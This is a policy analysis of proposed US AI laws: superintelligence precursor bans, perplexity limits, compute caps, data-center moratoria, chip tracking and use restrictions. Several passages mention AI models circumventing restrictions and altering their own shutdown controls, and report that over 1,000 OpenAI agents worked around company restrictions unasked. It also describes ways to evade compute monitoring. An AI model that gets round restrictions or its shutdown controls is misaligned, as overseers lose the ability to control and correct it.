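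The second definition avoids these problems but is almost impossible to test, because nobody can safely check whether a model can disempower humanity. An evaluator could test whether the model has some of the necessary abilities, such as copying itself or stealing money, but would then have to argue about whether those abilities together are enough.

The precursor traits come much closer to describing models already in use. Reason quotes the sponsors' press release as saying that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions match listed traits, and the magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier laboratories have already built. It argues that it is debatable whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

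It is unclear how much of AI research a system must "automate" to fall under the ban. Engineers have used ordinary programs for years to search for good training settings, which automates part of that research. If automating any part is enough, the ban covers software that nobody considers dangerous. A court would probably require a system to automate nearly the whole process, which current models may not be able to do.

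The case could then depend on what "greatly accelerate" means. If METR is right that the pace doubled, and AI caused just over half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.5 times the old one. AI would therefore have sped it up by about a third. If AI caused all of the increase, it would have doubled the pace. A prosecutor would call either speedup great, but a jury might not agree that a one-third speedup qualifies.

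Other traits raise similar problems. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and does so intentionally to the extent that a program can. Software that installs its own updates modifies its own functions. A chemistry model may help with weapons design, but so does a textbook, so the bill needs a baseline for comparison, like the one in Romney's 2024 bill.

The bill makes this worse by defining a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, that phrase might also cover a good memory or the ability to write code, since a superintelligence would surely have both. If the list is complete, the phrase does little more than explain why Congress chose those traits. Courts often read general words in light of the specific examples around them, which would help narrow the definition. It would be simpler to delete the phrase and define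 the six traits properly.

The sponsors have answers to some of these objections. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and mentioned medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. The sponsors would presumably say that the ban is partly meant to cover today's models, since they described those models' abilities as dangerous. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also argues that the bill only holds companies to commitments they have already made. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely without safeguards in place. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023.

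That is a good answer to companies that now call the idea unreasonable, but it doesn't make the wording suitable for a law. A company applying its own policy can decide what the terms mean and change its mind later, whereas a defendant is bound by a judge's interpretation.

### Recklessness and vague crimes

The criminal penalties in S. 5493 cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. A prosecutor would only have to show that an executive knew the next training run might well produce a model with a forbidden ability and went ahead without a good enough reason, not that the executive wanted such a model.

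The evidence would come from the company's internal records, such as test results on the previous model, forecasts for the next one, and messages from worried staff. Anthropic's securities filing could be used against it, but its lawyers would reply that expecting faster research in general is different from knowing that a particular training run would cross a particular line. The jury would also have to decide whether the risk was justified by weighing a possible cancer drug against a possible catastrophe, with very little evidence about either.

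Such a ban would also give companies a reason not to test their models, because those that test most carefully would produce the most evidence against themselves. A company that saw warning signs and stopped testing might be reckless for that reason, but one that never tested would be harder to convict. Congress could protect a developer that discovers a listed trait, stops at once and reports it, since the developer will already have "developed" the system by the time it finds the trait.

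A criminal law can also be too vague to enforce. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires Congress to define a crime clearly enough that ordinary people can tell what it forbids, and that police and prosecutors can't arbitrarily choose whom to punish. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each police officer could decide what that meant.

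*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the problem with "could lead to". The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and guess how dangerous it was, ignoring what the defendant had done. Someone applying "could lead to" would have to imagine a chain of future models and guess whether a trait in the defendant's model would eventually produce superintelligence, and no fact about that model would settle the question.

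The listed traits are safer from a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson* the Court said that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and a jury asked whether a model can hack into computers can look at what the model did in tests. *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) would also give the government good arguments. The Court allowed more vagueness there in rules for businesses, which can study a law or ask a regulator about it, and said that requiring proof of a guilty mind can make a vague law less unfair. But the Court tolerated less vagueness in laws with criminal penalties than in those with civil ones, and a recklessness requirement helps only if the defendant could have known what was forbidden.

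A court would probably not strike down the whole bill. A company whose model had planned and carried out attacks on its own would struggle to challenge the wording on the ground that it might be unclear when applied to a poker program. Prosecutions based on "could lead to" or on "most domains" look much weaker, and a defendant facing 20 years would have strong reason to argue that those phrases are unclear. The easiest fix is for the department to define each trait by regulation, with a test and a passing score, and for criminal penalties to start only after that. Until then, the bill could rely on fines and court orders.

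Violations of Khanna's planned bill may be easier to prove in one respect. A model that changes its own shutdown controls leaves a record in the company's logs, so the case would depend on an event instead of an ability. The bill's weak point is the phrase "on their own", because it's hard to say whether a model acted alone if it designs its successor and an engineer clicks "approve" without reading the design.

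### Looking for a limit that someone can measure

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested basing the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

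A language model gives every possible next word a probability. To calculate its perplexity, a tester takes a text the model hasn't seen and looks up the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a text has four words, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These multiply to 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Its average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a perplexity of about 1.6. A model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. Since lower scores mean better models, a legal limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

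A perplexity limit has advantages over the standard "exceeds human cognitive performance". A tester can calculate perplexity in an afternoon, and a developer can watch it fall during training and stop at a chosen value. It also captures improvements in method, which a limit on training compute misses. If a company gets the same predictions with half the computing power, the model's perplexity stays the same.

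But perplexity gives no natural point at which AI passes human ability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time, which were not superintelligent. Someone would have to choose the perplexity floor by looking at what models with different scores can do, which reopens the argument about which abilities are dangerous.

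Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

In the example above, a developer could easily game the test by altering the better model to report 0.5 wherever it had calculated 0.8. Its perplexity would rise from 1.6 to 2, further from the floor, while its top-ranked word stayed the same. A tester who saw only the reported probabilities might not notice. Even honest developers can get different scores, because they split text into tokens differently. If one model treats the four words as eight tokens and gives the whole text the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity is about 1.7 instead of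 2.8. Measuring perplexity per character fixes that, but the law would have to specify both this method and the text, and the text would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to fix. That stage of training can make a model much better at solving tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the floor would therefore put its money there. The result could be a model with a legal score and a greater ability to hack, plan or do AI research, which is roughly what S. 5493 sets out to prevent. (Kaplan works for a competitor, but the objection doesn't depend on that.)

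Perplexity might work better as a trigger for tests than as a limit. A law could require a developer to pause training at set perplexity scores, and after set amounts of reinforcement learning, and test the model for specific abilities before continuing. Congress might have to act even if every laboratory agreed, because competitors that jointly promise to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. A statute could exempt them and also bind any company that refused to join.

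## Limiting computing power and data centers

A limit on inputs, such as chips and data centers, can apply before there is any model to test, and an inspector can count chips without deciding whether a model is smarter than people. However, the limit also stops large models that would have been harmless.

The amount of computation used in a training run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each, times how long they run. A *compute cap* limits that total, as the pause in S. 5493 would at 10^25 operations. A halt to building data centers limits the number of chips but not how long they can run. Chip controls restrict who may have the chips and where.

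### The data center moratorium

S. 4214, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including any work already under way on the day of enactment.

A facility under common ownership or operation would count as an AI data center if it met either of two tests. The first is whether it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The second requires a capacity of more than 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling for its hardware or the ability to supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack, about what two eight-chip AI servers draw. The second test doesn't depend on AI use, so it would cover a supercomputer that only forecasts the weather. It might also cover El Capitan, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons supercomputer, which draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling.

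The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. Adding a rack must count, since the bill lists racks as part of a data center. Swapping a broken chip for an identical one probably doesn't count, but courts might have to decide whether swapping it for one twice as fast does.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Only one condition concerns safety. It would require the government to review and approve AI products before release to ensure that they don't threaten "the future of humanity", and it also covers privacy, civil rights and the well-being of working families. The other conditions concern jobs and data centers. Congress would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would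 have to create union jobs, and the communities around them could veto them.

Under these terms, the moratorium could continue because of electricity prices even if Congress enacted a strict licensing law for AI. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, since one Congress can't bind the next.

The Secretary of Energy could enforce the moratorium with subpoenas, written questions and inspections, but the bill sets no fine for building despite it. The bill lets the Secretary make "future permitting" depend on compliance, although local governments issue most building permits. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, energy, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, among other things. The reports wouldn't have to include how many chips a data center has or what anyone is training on them.

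### What existing chips can do

S. 4214 wouldn't restrict the use of existing data centers, which can train very large models. For example, a cluster might have 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40% utilization. The cluster would then perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in most of the bills, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10^27 in about 290 days.

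The table compares this cluster with two smaller ones. The 10^24 column and the 16-chip row come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

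| Cluster | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 5,000 chips | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months | 16 years |
| 16 chips | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |

The large cluster is easy to find. It draws about 130 megawatts before cooling, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per chip for the whole server, and a power company knows which customers use that much. But finding it isn't enough, because a developer could start and finish a forbidden run and copy the weights between two quarterly inspections. Some real data centers are faster still. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put the largest one operating, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Even if it held only H100s, it could reach 10^26 operations in about four days. Enforcing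 a cap on sites like that requires continuous monitoring or inspectors who work there.

The cluster of 5,000 chips draws about 6.5 megawatts and would be much easier to hide, but its owner would have to hide it for 19 months. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is Ho and Besiroglu's central estimate, the owner would finish sooner by waiting eight months and then training for nine and a half. A regulator can concentrate on big sites and ignore small ones while the threshold is high, but this gets harder as the threshold falls.

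### Watching the computing

Cloud companies, which rent out chips, already keep many of the records a regulator would want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware by how close each is to working, and rates billing records as ready now. These records show which chips a customer used, for how many hours, and with how much power and network traffic.

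Biden's 2023 order would have used cloud companies as informants. It covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast connections between the machines. The 100,000-chip cluster has a top speed of exactly 10^20, so it falls right on that line. A cluster half its size would have been exempt, though it could reach 10^26 in two months. (The order separately required developers to report the training run.)

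Counting chip-hours would catch more. At the speeds above, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could avoid the warnings by splitting the work among ten companies, each of which would record only about 7 million chip-hours. To detect this, somebody would have to add up the totals, which means identifying customers and their owners across the industry. Billing records also don't cover developers that own their data centers.

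Power meters and infrared images can find a large data center, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyzes power and network use together has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the training.

The most direct way to check how much computing power a developer uses would be a meter on the chip. H100s already have counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The European Union's reporting rules and Britain's voluntary system currently have no independent way to check the totals developers report, nor did Biden's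 order.

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal U.S. Senate bill, would require the Energy Department only to propose "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing inputs and cloud use, as part of a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would also have to explain how the rules could keep up with gains in efficiency. If Congress waited for the plan before paying for on-chip meters, the bill's seven-year testing program might expire before the meters were in wide use.

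### Tracking the chips

Congress has come closer to tracking the chips themselves, mainly because of smuggling. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on the schemes that investigators found.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to show where their chips are. One way is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested.

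Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed signals with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends using timed signals, with inspections to follow up leads, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that timed signals have significant shortcomings, which policymakers have given too little attention.

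The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't put that in writing or respond to requests for comment.

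The wording may also let exporters choose a weak method. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 would accept "periodic on-site audits" instead of signals, if the Commerce Department agreed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move chips beforehand. Requiring random visits at short notice would prevent this.

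In July, members of Congress moved to add this bill and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The text released on December 8 includes chip tracking, a role for Congress in approving exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). According to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in the same article, the legislation would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also require licenses for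 remote access to AI chips.

This has a much better chance of becoming law than S. 4214, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. But it wouldn't limit what an American developer can train. The tracking rule in the March text covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so a regulator enforcing a domestic cap would need a separate registry for chips in American data centers.

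### A cap by treaty

MIRI's draft treaty shows how much more a serious cap might need. The United States and China would lead a coalition to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and move any cluster above the 16-chip limit into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals but nearly every AI company.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, but further training of those models would have a lower cap, 10^23. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some existing models exceed the main cap, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computing produces a dangerous model, and setting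 the cap too high could be fatal.

The low cap makes hidden clusters more of a problem. A single 16-chip cluster would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but five linked clusters, with 80 chips costing about $2.5 million at MIRI's prices, would need one year. The treaty would count linked machines as a single cluster, so the owner would be breaking it, but inspectors would still have to find them. The draft also limits the memory in an unmonitored cluster, which makes it harder to train a large model across several of them.

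The treaty would also restrict research. MIRI admits it is "not excited" about that, but reasons that if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, the clusters that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, eventually to the size of home computers. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. In the United States, a ban on publishing machine-learning methods would face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a ban on publishing weights, because people read research papers.

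### Ways around a limit

A developer could spread one training run over several sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips would equal the large cluster in the example and take about a month to reach 10^26 if communication between them added no delay. Each would draw well under the 20 megawatts in S. 4214's equipment test. Ansari notes that newer training methods need much less communication between sites, which makes this more practical. S. 4214 combines "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", but a court would probably take that to mean physically connected, not linked by cable. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cluster size at which monitoring starts, or having internet providers look for unusual traffic. These measures are reasonable, but each would subject more people who have done nothing wrong to monitoring.

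Efficiency gains are harder to address. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, gives estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. One year of gains would cut a 19-month job on the 5,000-chip cluster to about six months at the slow rate, or ten days at the fast rate. A cap could delay AI development at the slow rate, but at the fast rate its effect would last little longer than the debate over passing it.

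A cap on training also doesn't cover the computing used to run models. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many sites running models, each too small to detect, could together rival one large deployment. Supporters of caps reply that this is why governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. But Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more dangerous successor. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, such a model may already exist, or soon will.

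A halt to construction does better on this point because it limits the chips available for running models as well as for training them. Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run AI agents had more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. S. 4214 would stop much of that growth in the United States if "upgrading" includes replacing old chips with faster ones.

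Companies would naturally respond to the moratorium by building data centers abroad. S. 4214 tries to prevent this by banning exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The United States doesn't have such laws, and probably no other country does, so the ban would initially cover practically the whole world, including Britain and Japan. With construction also halted at home, American companies would have almost nowhere to sell new AI chips.

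The export ban could still leave American developers free to rent chips already overseas. China also makes some of its own chips, and a worldwide ban would give every other country a reason to do the same. MIRI estimates that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, which is why it wants a treaty.

Barnett answers critics that governments needn't decide on a cap now, but should keep the option open by tracking chips while that is still fairly easy. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in a small number of large data centers. This concentration may not last. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. A registry started today would not include chips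 already sold, but they would soon be a small share of the total. Barnett warns that a small share could still be enough for a large secret training run.

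## Restricting particular uses

A usage restriction forbids a particular act, such as imitating a banker's voice, without restricting the model itself. A cap on computing power would block a model that could do this, even though the same model may also be able to read X-rays. Usage restrictions apply to users and *deployers*, the European Union's term for organizations that put an AI system into use. They don't need a computing threshold, since a model small enough to run on a laptop can produce an illegal video.

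Usage restrictions come in three forms. A *banned purpose* is an end, such as fraud, for which nobody may use AI. A *banned class of user* is a group, such as children, to whom a company may not offer a product. A *duty on the service* requires companies that offer a model, or host what people make with it, to prevent or undo misuse. Such a duty is easier to enforce because there are far fewer companies than users, but it also makes companies police their customers.

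### The law on intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act bans a particular use and also places a duty on services. Under the Act, knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent is a crime, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. An AI image counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real one. Threatening to publish is also a crime, but making such an image of an adult and keeping it is not.

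The duty on platforms took effect on May 19, 2026, a year after the criminal ban. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the law, a platform must give people a way to request removal and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 19 would owe about $1 million.

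The best-documented enforcement so far consists of warning letters. The FTC sent a first batch to at least 15 companies before the deadline, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After the deadline, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*, it sent new warnings to 12 companies that offered AI image-manipulation tools and seemed to have no proper way to request removal. In September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

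The duty may be hardest to apply to the AI tools, because it covers services that "primarily" provide a forum for users' content. An app that makes a nude image from a photograph and returns it only to the customer isn't obviously a forum. The DEFIANCE Act, which has passed the Senate, would let victims sue people who knowingly produce such images. Minnesota has gone further and banned the "nudification" technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block that law, and Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for the apps, called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. A ban on publishing the images is easier to defend in court but leaves the tools on sale.

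The 48-hour deadline can also lead platforms to remove lawful images, since they risk a fine for wrongly keeping an image but are protected if they remove one in good faith. The act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest its removal. According to Steptoe, the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act, a pending bill on unauthorized digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses, would add a counter-notice and penalties for false notices. Congress could copy those provisions into the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

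### Companions, campaign videos and fraud

As introduced in the Senate by Hawley and Blumenthal in October 2025, the GUARD Act would bar companies from offering minors an *AI companion*, a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Chatbot companies would have to verify every user's age by some method stronger than asking for a birth date. Their chatbots would have to regularly disclose that they aren't human. In August 2026, Steptoe listed both the House and Senate versions as introduced, with no further action.

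Companies can't exclude children without checking adults' ages too, so adults would lose some privacy. The definition is also hard to apply, because a teenager can confide in a chatbot designed for homework. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but it struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). A conversation about loneliness is closer to a video game than to pornography, so the ban on companions is more vulnerable in court than the disclosure requirements. The House passed a milder bill, the KIDS Act, on June 29, 2026, which would, among other things, require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI systems and not people, Steptoe reports.

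The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated media of federal candidates. It would exempt satire and news coverage that explains the doubts about the media's authenticity. Candidates could sue for damages and an injunction. As of August, the bill had not moved beyond introduction, according to Steptoe.

Political speech gets the strongest First Amendment protection, and a federal judge blocked most of a similar California law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). A candidate is also unlikely to get a court order before people vote if someone posts a fake video on the Friday before an election. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, introduced in 2026, would instead require a clear label on political communications that contain substantial AI-generated material. A label restricts less speech, but people determined to deceive voters are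 less likely than others to add one.

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would mostly increase the punishment for existing crimes. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft would raise maximum fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering from $1 million to $2 million and increase penalties when the offender uses AI. It would also add penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials. A separate House bill, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, would likewise raise penalties for financial crimes that use AI.

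Higher penalties may not deter many swindlers. Suppose a swindler has a 1% chance of conviction. Doubling the fine from $1 million to $2 million raises the expected fine from $10,000 to $20,000, and so would raising the chance of conviction to 2%. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence for deterrence from a higher chance of being caught than from longer sentences. Spending more on investigators would therefore probably deter more fraud than raising penalties. A penalty that depends on whether the offender used AI also needs a limit on its scope, or it might apply to someone who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent letter.

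### Europe's list of banned practices

The United States has no general list of forbidden AI uses, but the European Union has one in Article 5 of its AI Act. The article has applied since February 2025, and its original list has eight entries. A company that violates it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Most entries combine a technique with a setting or an effect. For example, Article 5 bans inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not ban it in shops. It bans manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Other entries cover social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Most of the bans apply to selling a system for the forbidden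 purpose as well as to using it, so a regulator can act against the supplier before any customer breaks the law. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use, and has exceptions for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim.

Companies can see what they can't do far more clearly from a list like this than from a phrase such as "could lead to superintelligence". But the list covers only what legislators have thought of, and adding an entry takes new legislation. Europe has since amended its law to ban nudification apps, with enforcement reportedly starting in December 2026 (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Such apps were already common when the original act took effect in 2024.

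Article 5 also doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A similar American list of prohibited uses with the same exemption would not have helped settle the year's largest dispute over how the government may use AI.

### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". No federal statute specifically bans using AI for either purpose, so the limits were only contractual. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place.

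According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded the right in fall 2025 to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

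On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. As the court pointed out, the designation treats a company as a threat to national security, while using the Act treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

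The Pentagon then relied on two different statutes, which led to lawsuits in two courts. Anthropic sued in California on March 9, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
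| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Early ruling | March 26: court blocks the government's actions | April 8: court lets the designation stand for now |
| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had denied the company a fair process and had violated the statute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the designation before it. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear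 the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes. The one before the D.C. Circuit applies to "any person", which describes an American supplier more easily than "an adversary", the term in the statute before Judge Lin. It also covers more ways to "manipulate" a product. But the judges saw the facts differently too. The D.C. Circuit emphasized that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing government work more than once, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Judge Lin found that an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Amodei had told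 the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

Lin's order also shows how weak a contractual limit can be. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might have learned of it only from a whistleblower or a news report. A contract also binds only the parties that sign it, so the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

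Thayer (2026) argues for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that the military faces too much uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason not to let a company decide during an operation whether its product may be used, but it doesn't apply to Congress, which could write the same two limits into law, bind every supplier equally and require inspectors general to check compliance. In a March passage reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that the choice between the two sides' positions was a "public policy question" and not one for the court. An "all lawful uses" contract gives Americans no protection from AI surveillance beyond what the law already provides.

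### Whether regulating use is enough

People who oppose limits on building or releasing models often say that Congress should regulate use instead. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who cofounded the AI research group Google Brain, argued against a California safety bill in 2024 by comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The Great American AI Act draft would partly follow this division by displacing state laws aimed at AI model development for three years while leaving states free to regulate use.

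The argument for restricting particular uses depends on three premises: that harm comes from use, that the authorities can identify and deter the users, and that they can act in time.

Fraud supports the claim that harm comes from use, because a model that can imitate a voice costs nobody money until someone uses it to make a call. Biological weapons mostly support it too, because instructions for making one harm nobody until a person follows them. The claim fits less well when an agent acts without instruction. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked around the company's restrictions, though nobody had asked them to. Defenders could reply that OpenAI was using the agents, but developers run their models throughout training and testing, so a law that counted running a model as use would also regulate development.

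Identifying users is difficult even in fraud cases, where payments leave records. A company that sells access to a model can keep logs and close accounts, but a swindler abroad who runs a downloaded model avoids the logs and may be beyond the reach of American courts. Police still catch some swindlers, and the rest have to keep finding new ways to collect money.

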